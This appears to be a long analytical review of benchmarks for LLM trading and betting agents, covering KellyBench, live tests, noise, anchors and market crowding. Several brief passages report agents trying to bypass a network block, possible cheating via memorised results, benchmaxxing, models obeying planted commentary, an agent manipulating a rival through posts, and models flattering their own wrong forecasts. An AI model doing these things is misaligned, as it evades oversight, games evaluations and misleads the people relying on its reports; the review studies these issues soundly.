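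Showing Claude the rubric comes closer to testing whether better methods cause better results. Claude's rubric score doubled, although it didn't follow all the advice, and its average loss nearly disappeared. But returns in the runs without the rubric have a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the three runs with the rubric vary as much, the 10.5-point improvement in returns has a standard error of about 18 points, so luck could easily explain it. The higher rubric score is unsurprising, since Claude could see how it would be graded.

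Other kinds of help were less effective. Grady and colleagues gave Claude a research report and more than 30 academic papers on football forecasting and betting. In a further set of runs, they also replaced their own harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's standard one. The average final bankroll fell in both cases, but three runs each are too few to show that the changes did harm. The papers didn't raise the rubric score. Claude read the report but not all of the papers, and mainly responded by using the Dixon–Coles model, a well-known forecasting method from 1997, more. Grady and colleagues suggest that models may be poor at judging which research is important.

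### Is the comparison fair?

The Premier League is one of the hardest betting markets to beat, and the agents lacked some of the information behind the odds. They had no data on players' movements or on set pieces such as corners and free kicks. The odds were also from just before the match, so they might reflect late injuries that the agents didn't know about.

Grady and colleagues reply that the low rubric scores show how much of the available data the agents left unused. Most ignored the detailed player statistics, for example. They point out that a bettor can make up for missing information by blending a forecast with the odds, as the gambler Bill Benter did in horse racing. These points support using the test to measure progress in method, but they don't show that a better method would have made a profit. A blended forecast is closer to the odds and may leave too small an edge to cover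 the overround.

That margin also makes the best two results look worse. With an overround of 5.3%, a bettor with no edge loses about 5% of every stake on average. Someone who staked a total of 1.6 times their starting bankroll over the season would lose about 8% of that bankroll, close to GPT-5.4's average loss of 7.9%. Grady and colleagues argue that the margin doesn't invalidate the results because most models lost more than 10%. That argument is convincing for the three weakest models, but GPT-5.4 and Claude may have been close to breaking even before the margin. Grady and colleagues are considering switching to sharper odds, which they regard as a better test of market efficiency.

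The human results are less impressive than they look in the table. The specialist made only 39 bets, and by the specialist's own model, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money over those bets. That puts the expected profit only about 0.3 standard deviations above zero. An AI researcher with no betting experience, also given a week, lost 4.3%. Both people may have remembered parts of the season, as the models could. The specialist's rubric score is better evidence of a skilled approach than the profit is, though it may only reflect professional habits the specialist shares with the people who wrote the rubric.

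A Dixon–Coles model, a decades-old method, lost 15.4% when used alone. GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi would have done better on average by running it unchanged. Grady and colleagues write that the method outperformed every model tested, but their results put GPT-5.4 and Claude ahead of it.

A rubric written by human experts could also penalise a good strategy that no human would use. For example, an agent might lose points for not tracking team strength, even if it found a profitable pattern without doing so. The link between rubric scores and returns is some evidence that the rubric rewards good strategies, but only for the conventional ones in these 25 runs. A test maker could hide the profits from the graders, then examine any agent that earns consistently high returns with a low rubric score to see whether it has found a new strategy or a way to cheat.

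All five models may have read about the season's results in training. Besides instructing the agents to follow rules, Grady and colleagues blocked network access and disqualified any agent that tried three times to get around the block. They saw no agent change its rules to suit particular matches, as one using remembered results might, and they take the losses as further evidence that memory didn't help much. But memory could have reduced a loss without turning it into a profit, and it could have helped some models more than others. The rubric is a useful safeguard because an agent earns no points for method by remembering a score.

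A single season can't show whether the ranking would hold in another. At about $2,000 per run for a model like GPT-5.4, ten seasons with five runs each would cost about $100,000 per model. KellyBench already includes scenarios from other periods, but they are meant for training agents. Developers can therefore train on scenarios very similar to the test season, which creates a risk of benchmaxxing, or tuning a model to score well on a benchmark without improving its general ability. General Reasoning's OpenReward platform lists more than 330 such training environments, according to AI Engineer.

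### From a replay to a live season

Like any replay, KellyBench doesn't get harder by itself. Grady and colleagues plan a live version once models start to do well or seem to be exploiting what they remember. Either sign would be hard to interpret, because a sudden profit in the replay could come from skill, memory or training on similar seasons. Running a small live test alongside the replay from the start would make such a profit easier to explain.

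In their live World Cup test, Ding and colleagues also measured more than profit, without using expert graders. The test included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both newer than the versions in KellyBench. For each model, they measured whether stakes rose with the probability the model gave its pick. The correlation was 0.85 for Grok but −0.20 for Claude, which bet the most on unlikely outcomes that it considered underpriced.

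The paper describes Grok's staking as similar to Kelly's rule. This overstates the similarity, because Kelly stakes depend on how far an estimate exceeds the price, and Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with that difference. Claude's larger stakes on long shots weren't necessarily a staking error, since betting more on a long shot is correct if it is underpriced by enough. Claude's main problem was that its long shots tended to lose.

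After each match, the models also received the final score and judged their own forecasts. Gemini called 86% of its wrong picks incorrect, while GPT-5.5 did so for only 36% and called another 55% "partially correct". That label can be reasonable when a forecast gave the actual result a good chance. But models describe their mistakes so differently that a test maker shouldn't measure an agent's performance by its own account.

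Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both football tests, and the staking rules greatly affected its results. In the World Cup test, it could stake up to $100 on every match, regardless of earlier losses. It staked an average of $84 per match and finished with a profit. In KellyBench, where losses carried over, one Gemini run placed 13 bets worth 38% of its bankroll on the second matchday and never recovered.

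## Comparing models tested at different times

A replay such as KellyBench gives every model the same matches, so its scores stay comparable for years. A live market can get harder over time, but this makes returns from different years difficult to compare. If a model earns 4% one year and its successor earns 1% the next, the successor isn't necessarily worse, because other traders may have improved, prices may have moved less, or there may have been fewer mispricings to find.

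Differences in how much profit a market offers can easily affect scores more than differences between models. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) had LLMs write trading strategies and ran them on several assets over the same five years. Gemini 3 Pro's strategies had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.81 on Apple shares and 0.18 on Microsoft shares, while those of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.76 and 0.15. Changing the stock changed the Sharpe ratio more than ten times as much as changing the model, and changing the years could plausibly matter as much.

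### Rerunning an older model

The usual remedy is an anchor, an older model that the test maker runs again alongside the new one. In the example, suppose the older model loses 3% when it trades in the second year. The newer model then leads by

1% − (−3%) = 4 points

on that year's scale. The older model's fall from 4% to −3% is a rough measure of how much harder the market became for it.

The lead is still only valid for that year. If the two models made the same trades in a market where prices moved twice as much, the gap would be about eight points. To compare leads from different years, a test maker should divide each one by the volatility of the gap, or compare the accuracy of the models' forecasts instead.

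An anchor's training data also goes out of date. A model whose training ended two years ago may lack current information about a company's main product or who runs the central bank, so it could fall behind a newer model that reasons no better. A news search helps, but the older model has to look up facts that the newer one learned in training. One check is to run both models again with names and dates hidden. If the newer model's lead shrinks, some of it probably came from more recent training data.

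Developers also withdraw old models, and outsiders can't rerun a closed model once it is gone. A model with downloadable weights is a safer anchor because the test maker can keep a copy. It doesn't have to be among the best models, but its prompt and tools must also stay the same. A simple trading rule never goes out of date and nobody can withdraw it, but its results depend heavily on market conditions, as those of the trend-following rule did in the US replay. It is therefore better to use several kinds of anchor than just one.

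Noise is the hardest problem to fix. With the volatility and correlation assumed earlier for two models trading on the same days, the gap between their returns has a standard error of 8.9 points after one year. A four-point lead is less than half a standard error, and a model would have to keep leading by an average of four points a year for about 20 years before the gap reached two standard errors.

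Chaining comparisons across years increases the standard error. If model B beats A by four points in one year and C beats B by three in the next, C seems to be seven points better than A, but the standard error of that sum is 12.6 points. It is better to run A every year, for as long as it is available, and compare C with it directly.

### Can anyone repeat a live result?

Zhang and colleagues argue that live trading tests have a "reproducibility crisis". Each result is specific to the weeks when the test ran, and nobody can repeat those weeks. They add that the models' decisions are too unstable for a single run to mean much.

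To measure this instability, they had six models trade bitcoin once a day throughout 2025. Each model received the last 30 days of prices and some common indicators, and replied with "buy", "hold" or "sell". A purchase used all the money, a sale closed the whole position, and there were no trading costs. Each model ran five times with its temperature, which controls randomness in its choice of words, set to zero. Identical prompts should then in principle produce identical answers, but rounding differences and the way some models route text through their internal parts can still change the output.

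Any two runs of Gemini 3 Pro chose the same action on only 36–48% of days, although agreement was 61% by another of the paper's measures. One run lost nearly half its money while others roughly broke even. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 88% agreement, but its returns still ranged from about +5% to −20%. Much of the 88% agreement could be due to chance, because GPT-5.2 held on about 80% of days. If it bought and sold equally often but on random days, two runs would still agree about 66% of the time.

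These runs were a replay, so the instability isn't specific to live tests. Running many copies of each model would reduce the instability in both replays and live tests. Weeks of live testing can also be partly repeated. If the organisers record every prompt, price and news item, others can later run the same model through the same weeks, which still won't be in its training data because its training ended earlier. They can't recreate how other traders would have reacted to the model's orders, which matters most in thin markets.

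*AlphaForgeBench* avoids unstable daily decisions by grading code. A model receives a description of a strategy and writes a program that decides each day whether to hold an asset or cash. The benchmark then runs the program on two cryptocurrencies and five US shares from 2021 to 2025, charging 0.1% per trade. The program always makes the same decisions on the same data, so the only randomness comes from how the model writes the program. Results varied about a tenth as much across five attempts at the same task as they did between tasks.

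Of the 903 tasks, 633 came from sources such as brokers' reports and academic papers. The other 270 have three levels. The first spells out every rule, the second leaves out important settings, and the third gives only a goal. On the first level, the six models' average Sharpe ratios were within 0.03 of each other, and Zhang and colleagues call the skill tested there nearly saturated. On the third, the averages ranged from 0.33 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro.

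That gap is repeatable, but it may not measure skill at designing strategies. On the third level, Gemini's programs earned 25.2% a year with a volatility of 33.4%, and DeepSeek's earned 9.9% with a volatility of 14.2%, so their returns per unit of volatility were similar (0.75 and 0.70). Gemini's programs may simply have spent more time invested, in assets that mostly rose. A buy-and-hold row would help settle this, but the main results tables don't include one. The models may also have known from their training which assets did well in those years.

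Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that writing a strategy and trading day by day are different abilities. Grading a model on its strategy code doesn't test whether it can read the news, react to surprises or get orders filled. The price history is also fixed, so the test lacks the increasing difficulty that made markets attractive as a benchmark.

### When the entrants make up the market

So far, the market has been outside the test. If the tested models, or other agents built on them, do much of the trading, each entrant will affect the others' scores.

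Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a simple rule for how trades move prices:

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / N

N is the number of traders, and δ is small in a market where large orders hardly move the price. Suppose a share is worth $1 more than its price and each purchase raises the price by 10 cents. If a single copy of a model buys one share, it earns $1. If ten copies buy one share each, one after another, the first earns $1, the second 90 cents and the tenth 10 cents, for an average of 55 cents. The average score almost halves although the model is the same, and the copies' scores differ only because of the order in which they bought.

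An anchor doesn't fully correct for this, because the older model now competes with the newer one for the same mispricings. In a prediction market, the two may even trade with each other. If the true chance of an event is 60% and the newer model buys from the older one at 55 cents, the newer model gains five cents per contract on average and the older model loses five. Their scores then differ by ten cents, though the newer model would have earned the same five cents buying from an outside trader.

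How crowded such a market becomes depends on how alike the models are. Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. They then measured how closely the remaining parts matched between models. Pairs of more capable models matched more closely, and whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference. The 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

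If the remaining parts have a variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over N models is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more models join, but the second doesn't. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging even an unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent traders. In a benchmark, similarity between models reduces the noise in the gap between their returns, but it can also leave little difference to measure.

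*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found such bunching in experimental markets where human participants tend to produce bubbles and crashes. LLMs usually traded close to the asset's true value, and their final portfolios varied less than those of humans.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments using LLMs and found that they followed the crowd less than people do, relying mainly on their own information. But models can still make the same trade without copying each other if they have the same information and interpret it alike. That may be why the memecoin agents, which all used the same model, crowded into the same trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that none of the studies it reviewed had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.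 *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, found no studies of how large numbers of agents together affect prices.

Simulations suggest that a growing share of LLM traders could make a market either harder or easier to profit in. Ross and colleagues simulated a single asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As LLMs replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely, leaving less for a newcomer to exploit. When only LLMs traded, the price was off by an average of $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's error was smaller because it placed larger orders when it detected a mispricing, so the market's accuracy depended on how much the models traded as well as on their ability.

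Adding misleading commentary reversed the effect. In every round, all the agents read in eight comments that the asset's displayed value was 25–30% too high. When only LLMs traded, the pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline level. A trader who ignored the commentary could have made a large profit. But the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so some of the error may reflect obedience rather than poor judgement.

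Entrants can also profit by misleading each other. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a trading program controlled an LLM that posted on a simulated social network. By learning to manipulate a rival that traded on sentiment, the program raised its profit by about 50%, which a leaderboard would record as better trading.

### Lopez-Lira's simulated market

If the opponents determine the score, a test maker can try to control them. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) presents a simulated stock market that makes this possible. The market has one stock, which pays an average dividend of $1.40 per share each round, while cash earns 5% interest, so each share is worth $1.40 / 0.05, or $28. In each round, every agent sees information such as recent prices, the order book and its own holdings. It then estimates the stock's value, predicts the next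 price and places its orders. The software processes the orders in random sequence so that no agent is always first.

A short instruction gives each agent its role. A value investor should buy when the share is cheap, a momentum trader should follow price trends, and a market maker should offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. In one round, an agent told only to profit from inefficiencies worked out that the share was worth $28, saw it trading at $29, and offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

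The agents followed their roles consistently, even when doing so lost them money. The price either moved towards $28 or formed a bubble, depending on the mix of agents. Lopez-Lira concludes in an earlier draft that a prompt's success depends on the other prompts in the market and on the models that interpret them. A model that does well among optimistic traders may do badly among value investors, so its profit depends on the other traders as well as on the model.

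Scores also depend on how the agents' shares are valued at the end. If Lopez-Lira's market runs for a known number of rounds, the agents redeem their shares at the true value. If it has no known end, the shares are valued at the last market price. Suppose the true value is $28 and a bubble leaves the price at $56. An agent with 20 shares has $560 in stock under the first rule and $1,120 under the second. The first rule is better for a benchmark because it doesn't reward an agent for holding overpriced shares at the end.

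Lopez-Lira's draft also proposes a standard set of reference agents, some following fixed rules and others running on LLMs with fixed prompts. If the test maker never changes this set, profits from 2026 and 2030 can be compared directly. But the opponents then never improve, so models can learn to beat them and the test can saturate. Replacing them with stronger agents would make the test harder again, but profits from before and after the change would no longer be directly comparable.

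### Raising the difficulty without a market

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) handles the trade-off between difficulty and comparability by generating its tasks from formulas. It gives an agent 100 attempts at one of three business problems. In one, the agent assigns workers to tasks without knowing anyone's preferences, and after each attempt it learns of one or more flaws in the assignment. In the others, it buys equipment within a budget or sets prices as demand changes. Each problem has a known best possible answer, so the score shows how close the agent came to it.

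The test maker can raise the difficulty by adding workers and tasks while keeping the easier levels for comparison. In the original experiments, three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) showed substantial ability on the basic level, but none came close to the maximum score on the medium or hard levels. GPT-4o and Gemini had nearly identical scores on MMLU, but their scores differed clearly on most of these tasks.

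Unlike a market, *EconEvals* has no opponents or real events. Demand in its pricing task changes in a predictable pattern, which would attract other traders in a real market. The code is public and can generate unlimited practice tasks, so developers could train models on close copies of the test.

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four versions of the same historical cryptocurrency data. One is unaltered, one adds random noise, one adds misleading price movements such as false breakouts, and one plants false signals aimed at common trading rules. Because everything else stays the same, the difference in a model's results between versions shows how much the tampering affects it. A run takes hours at most, while Yuan and colleagues note that one round of the live test LiveTradeBench takes 50 days.

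Seven models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 on all four versions. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded or just bought and held, which would explain why the false signals didn't affect them. Gemma 3 27B had the highest average but fell from 62.7 on the unaltered data to 34.2 with noise. GPT-4o did better with false signals (49.1) than without them (43.1), so tampering doesn't reliably make the test harder. The tampering also follows a fixed procedure, whereas a real manipulator would change tactics once traders caught on. Yuan and colleagues can add new price data to prevent contamination, but scores on the new data would again need an anchor to be comparable with earlier ones.

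Another approach is to let the best model decide when the test gets harder and then recalibrate the scores. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, did this with agents that prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents rewrite their own code from one generation to the next. After a generation in which the best agent solves more than 30% of the 76 problems, the software replaces up to six that every agent solved. The replacements are harder once the best agent has mastered a level. That agent then takes the new test, and the software updates a difficulty coefficient c:

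new c = old c × (score on the old test / score on the new test)

An agent's adjusted score is its raw score times c. If the best agent solves 40% of the old test and 32% of the new one, c rises by a factor of 1.25, which leaves that agent's adjusted score unchanged.

Over 15 generations, c rose from 1 to 3.17. Results on a separate, fixed set of 244 problems show that the adjusted scale drifted. A leading agent from generation 2 solved 61.8% of its test, and one from generation 9 solved 32.9% of its test. Multiplying these rates by their coefficients, 1.11 and 2.07, gives both agents an adjusted score of about 0.68. But on the fixed problems, the earlier agent solved 38.9% and the later one 11.9%, slightly less than the initial agent.

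The later agent may have adapted too closely to the changing test. Luck is another possible cause, because the best agent in a generation probably had a lucky score. When it does worse on the next test, the formula counts the whole drop as added difficulty. This would be a bigger problem in trading, where luck matters more. If last year's winner becomes the anchor, it will probably do worse this year, which makes its successor look better than it is. A test maker should choose the anchor before seeing any results.

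Li and colleagues could detect the drift because they had fixed problems and a computer that could check every proof. A market has neither, though a test maker could keep a replay as a fixed check. The proof test depends on a supply of harder problems, and its pool held only 365.

Epoch AI links many tests instead of renewing one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combine about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on a single scale, which Epoch AI publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Leaving aside points from guessing, an S-shaped curve of this kind can be written as

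expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit more capable scores 73%. Near the top, a one-unit improvement raises the score only from 95% to 98%. Models tested only on an old benchmark can be compared with models tested only on a new one if some other models took both, because those models' scores show how much harder the new benchmark is. On this scale, the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

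The index needs no new model runs, but it depends on people continuing to write new benchmarks, a need that using markets as a benchmark was supposed to remove. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the index also reduces ability to one number and inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks, including benchmaxxing (optimizing models for benchmark scores).

The same method could link seasons of a live arena. Each season would count as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty, and several models would have to compete in consecutive seasons to link one season to the next. The score would need to have a fixed range, so it could be the share of weeks in which a model beats the index. If luck largely decides a season's results, its estimated slope will be close to zero, and the season will hardly affect any model's estimated capability.

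## What a trading score says about a model's abilities

Even if a test could prove that one agent trades better than another, the profits alone wouldn't show which ability made the difference. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), an agent's return depends on its information sources, the model's own knowledge, the prompt, the division of roles, the tools, the risk rules and chance.

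The football and coin-style bets used earlier show how much each factor can matter. Suppose again that an event has a true chance of 60%, a contract on it costs 50 cents, and the model estimates 58%. With full Kelly stakes, the agent's money grows by 1.93% per bet. The first row of the table shows this case, and each later row changes one thing.

| Ingredient | What changes | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
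| None | Nothing | +1.93% |
| Forecasting | The model estimates 55% | +1.50% |
| Bet sizing | The agent always stakes half its money | −3.40% |
| Following rules | The agent forgets the Kelly rule on every fifth bet and stakes half its money | +0.87% |
| Adapting | The true chance falls to 50% and the agent keeps its old estimate | −1.30% |
| Data access | A better data feed brings the estimate to 60% | +2.01% |
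| Speed | Faster traders move the price to 57 cents before the order arrives | +0.10% |
| Harness | The software adds two cents to the price of each contract | +1.21% |

In this example, a late order or a forgotten rule does more damage than a noticeably worse forecast. Real agents have similar problems. In KellyBench, several agents wrote code for sizing their bets and never used it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that users' settings largely determined how much leverage the agents took.

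### Why losses and profits are both ambiguous

An agent may fail to make money because its model is weak or because prices are already accurate. None of the runs in rta-bench-1 had a significant alpha, but Wang points out that the agents had only public prices, published headlines and a single prompt. An agent with proprietary data or a tested signal would be a different system, even if it used the same model.

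A profit can come from skill, luck, risk taking or better data. In the example above, the model that estimates 55% is the worse forecaster. But a data feed that raises its estimate to 59% would make its money grow by 1.99% per bet, and it would overtake the model that estimates 58% without the feed.

A single season's result should change one's opinion of a model only slightly. Suppose that a capable model makes a profit in 60% of seasons and a weak one in 45%, and that a new model is equally likely to be either. The probability that it is capable falls from 50% to 42% after one losing season, or rises to 57% after one profitable season.

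A poor trading result also doesn't rule out strong abilities in other areas. A model that analyses a company's accounts perfectly and arrives at the market's own valuation has no reason to trade, so it earns nothing, and neither does a model that can't read accounts and stays in cash. The score doesn't distinguish between these two models' accounting skills, so it is even less informative about how well they write software or prove theorems.

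### Do better models trade better?

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) compared trading results with a general ranking of models. It gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, simulated portfolios for 50 trading days from 18 August to 24 October 2025. One portfolio could hold cash and the shares of 15 large US companies. The other could hold either side of ten Polymarket contracts, on questions such as whether the US would have a recession in 2025. The models received prices, their current holdings and recent news, and decided what percentage of the portfolio to put into each asset. They couldn't sell short, and the software didn't simulate how orders get filled.

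All 21 models made money trading shares, with returns from 1.8% for the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 6.3% for GPT-4.1. On Polymarket, 17 of them lost money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained 20.5% there, while the same Qwen3 model lost 57.6%.

Yu and colleagues measured general ability with scores from LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The rank correlation between these scores and returns was 0.054 in shares and −0.38 on Polymarket. They conclude that models with strong general ability don't necessarily trade well, and that static tests miss something that markets measure.

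With only 21 models, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.5 for shares and from about −0.7 to +0.1 for Polymarket. Luck in the trading results also hides any real relationship:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(repeatable share)

The repeatable share is the part of the variation in trading results that would recur in another period. If it is 10%, general ability would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with trading results, even if it were perfectly correlated with trading skill.

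In the stock market, repeatable differences between models may well have explained little of the variation in returns. The models' returns had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and luck alone would have produced one of about 1.5 points if their portfolios had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The trading scores may therefore have measured very little ability of any kind, so their low correlation with LMArena scores is weak evidence that trading requires a different kind of ability.

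Yu and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had no advantage, but their results are less clear. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came second in trading shares, with a gain of 6.0%, and second from last on Polymarket, with a loss of 54.8%.

To check whether the agents were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each day's portfolio had taken effect several days late. A delay should lower the returns of a trader that reacts to news, but not of one that trades at random. On Polymarket, the average return fell by about two points. In shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference, while longer delays lowered returns.

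The drop in returns on shares may simply be due to a shorter test period. The formula for delayed returns cuts days from both ends, so a 16-day delay leaves 18 days out of 50, and fewer days in a rising market mean a smaller gain. This objection doesn't apply to Polymarket, where most models were losing money. But two points is a small effect in a test where the best and worst models finished 78 points apart.

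*Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong (HKU) Business School, reports a similar mismatch with newer models. The school's live test, Agentic Trader, began in April 2026 and is separate from AI-Trader, which Fan and colleagues built at the same university. Ten models each started with $100,000 and traded major currency pairs, precious metals and a US share index for six weeks, with the same tools and leverage settings.

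Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%. Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also did well, GPT-5.4 roughly broke even, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost substantially. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, while Grok 4.1 Fast made about 200. Trading more often didn't reliably lead to higher returns.

HKU Business School found that these results didn't fully match its earlier rankings of models' reasoning, and concludes that static benchmarks are no longer sufficient. But luck could also explain the mismatch. If ten independent traders had no skill and their accounts had a yearly volatility of about 24%, the best and worst would typically finish 25 percentage points apart after six weeks. An account reaches that volatility by trading a currency pair with 8% volatility at three times leverage. The school also cautions that six weeks is only a snapshot.

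Two of the models had very different results in KellyBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 came second and Kimi K2.5 came last. The two tests differ in almost everything, from the market to the length of the run, so both rankings could be right. But they suggest opposite conclusions about which of these two models is the better trader.

### The same model in four agent designs

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena to compare the effect of the model with that of the agent design around it. The study combined four designs with five models released between May 2024 and May 2025. From 1 August to 30 September 2025, each agent decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold Tesla shares, shares in the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. All the agents received the same prices and news summaries.

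InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory of its past trades. TradeAgent imitates a trading firm, with analysts, researchers who debate their findings, a trader and risk managers. In HedgeFundAgent, two managers combine the opinions of sixteen specialised sub-agents, some modelled on famous investors. DeepFundAgent uses news, price indicators and a memory of earlier portfolio changes.

The table shows the returns on Tesla, with averages calculated from them.

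| Model | InvestorAgent | TradeAgent | HedgeFundAgent | DeepFundAgent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +33.0% | −4.3% | −29.2% | +13.9% | +3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | +40.8% | −38.7% | −29.2% | −5.5% | −8.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +10.6% | +21.9% | −29.2% | −8.0% | −1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +11.6% | −6.6% | −29.2% | −15.4% | −9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +28.9% | −5.4% | −29.2% | −7.0% | −3.2% |
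| Average | +25.0% | −6.6% | −29.2% | −4.4% | |

GPT-4.1 gained 40.8% in one design and lost 38.7% in another, trading the same share over the same two months. The averages for the four designs differ by up to 54 points, while those for the five models differ by up to only 13. This fits Qian and colleagues' conclusion that design affects results more than the choice of model does.

The model still mattered a great deal in some designs. In TradeAgent, switching models changed the return by 61 points. On each of the four assets, HedgeFundAgent had the same return with every model. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the way it combines many opinions, which reduces the influence of any one model. Whatever the cause, a test using this design couldn't have distinguished between the models.

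The gap between designs may also depend more on whether they tended to buy or sell than on how well they reasoned. Tesla rose 46.9% in those two months, more than any of the 20 agents earned, so a design that tended to buy had a large advantage over one that tended to sell. On bitcoin, HedgeFundAgent kept betting on falling prices even though the news was mostly optimistic. Each combination ran only once, and the models were close in age, so the experiment doesn't show what a much stronger model would add.

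Metaculus, a forecasting platform, reached a similar conclusion after its autumn 2025 tournament for forecasting bots. It surveyed 39 developers, 29 of them prize winners, and compared their answers with the leaderboard and the bots' logs. It found that choices about the surrounding software make a much larger difference when everyone uses a leading model. This is partly arithmetic, since the models explain less of the variation when they are all good.

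A fair comparison of models needs more than one harness. If model A beats model B in three different harnesses, the lead is probably due to the model itself, but if A wins in only one, that harness may suit A better than B.

### Testing the parts separately

The trading firm Optiver tested some of the skills that trading requires separately. *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes how Quintin Brown, a trader at the firm, gave LLMs the exam that Optiver sets its interns and then a simulation designed for traders with six months' experience. The text of the post, which was online by June 2026, doesn't name the models, so their results are hard to compare with those of later models.

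The median intern scores 61% on the exam, and the models were broadly comparable to interns in many areas. They handled most of the mathematics and understood trading concepts, but made more mistakes on harder questions, such as how to price contracts around an election. Newer models did better than older ones on both tests, but still did worse than Optiver's traders in the simulation.

The models' main weakness was failing to act consistently on what they knew. A model would correctly adjust its price after new information and trade on that information, then fail to adjust again when more arrived. Models could also explain adverse selection, the risk that whoever accepts your offer knows more than you do. But after correctly identifying a better-informed trader, they sometimes traded with that trader anyway, at prices that implied an expected loss.

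The models also bet too little. When a trade had a positive expected value, they often made it too small or hedged it away, and Optiver counts this among their weakest areas. This can be sensible in a real market, but in a game with known odds, an examiner can calculate the best bet and mark a smaller one as a mistake.

Separate tests like these cost much less to run than months of trading, but they can't fully replace it because some failures appear only when an agent has to do everything at once for a long time.

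### When a return is evidence for deployment

*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye et al., May 2026) argues that nobody should treat the reported returns of LLM trading agents as evidence that the agents are ready to use. harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* summarises the argument and quotes the paper's conclusion.

Ye and colleagues distinguish four things a study might offer: a historical backtest, a prototype, a claim that a system is deployable, and a claim of autonomous trading ability. Each needs its own minimum of evidence, and they propose six reporting requirements so that readers can tell which one a study offers. They object that high Sharpe ratios from short tests, on periods that the models' training data may cover, reappear in abstracts and talks as if they proved the systems were deployable.

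Such returns are unreliable because of contamination, omitted trading costs, and short samples from which researchers picked the best of many attempts. To support a claim that a model is deployable, a developer would therefore need results from after the model's training cutoff, with realistic costs and order fills, over a long enough period, and with a correction for every version tried. A live arena's design solves only the contamination problem.

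Ye and colleagues argue that three gaps would remain even if a study did all this.

- A model's stated confidence is not a probability that one can bet on. In Alpha Arena, for example, the models' confidence had no connection with their results.
- Telling a convincing story about a trade is different from carrying it out with the right numbers.
- What a model absorbed in training can act as a hidden exposure. A model that has read a great deal of praise for technology companies may keep buying their shares, and will look skilled whenever they rise.

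These gaps exist in current agents but don't look permanent. In the World Cup test, for example, the best model's probabilities were almost as accurate as the bookmakers' odds. Test makers can measure the gaps by checking calibration, comparing orders with plans, and estimating exposures, and developers can work on all three.

The paper recommends dividing the work instead of letting an LLM run everything. The LLM extracts information from news, company filings and transcripts, and a separate statistical model makes the forecast. Other modules then correct the probabilities, manage risk, size the bets and place the orders. This system is easier to check because one can test each part and replace a bad one. But its profit would be an even less informative benchmark for LLMs, since the LLM would no longer make most of the decisions.

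### Measuring understanding without trading

The earnings benchmark by Koijen and Levy, at the University of Chicago, drops trading profit altogether and scores models on how well they predict share-price reactions, usually within one day. Koijen and Levy compare each prediction with the abnormal return, which is the share's movement after removing what market-wide factors explain. They then combine the model's predictions with the standard earnings surprise, which is the difference between reported and expected profits, and calculate

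R² = 1 − (unexplained variation / total variation)

One test used three leading models of the time to explain stock returns around earnings announcements. The sample was 1,849 US announcements from the fourth quarter of 2025, according to *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs* (LeCompte, 2026). The best systems raised R² from 8% with standard measures to nearly 20%. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* gives lower figures of about 5% for the earnings surprise alone and about 17% for the best models.

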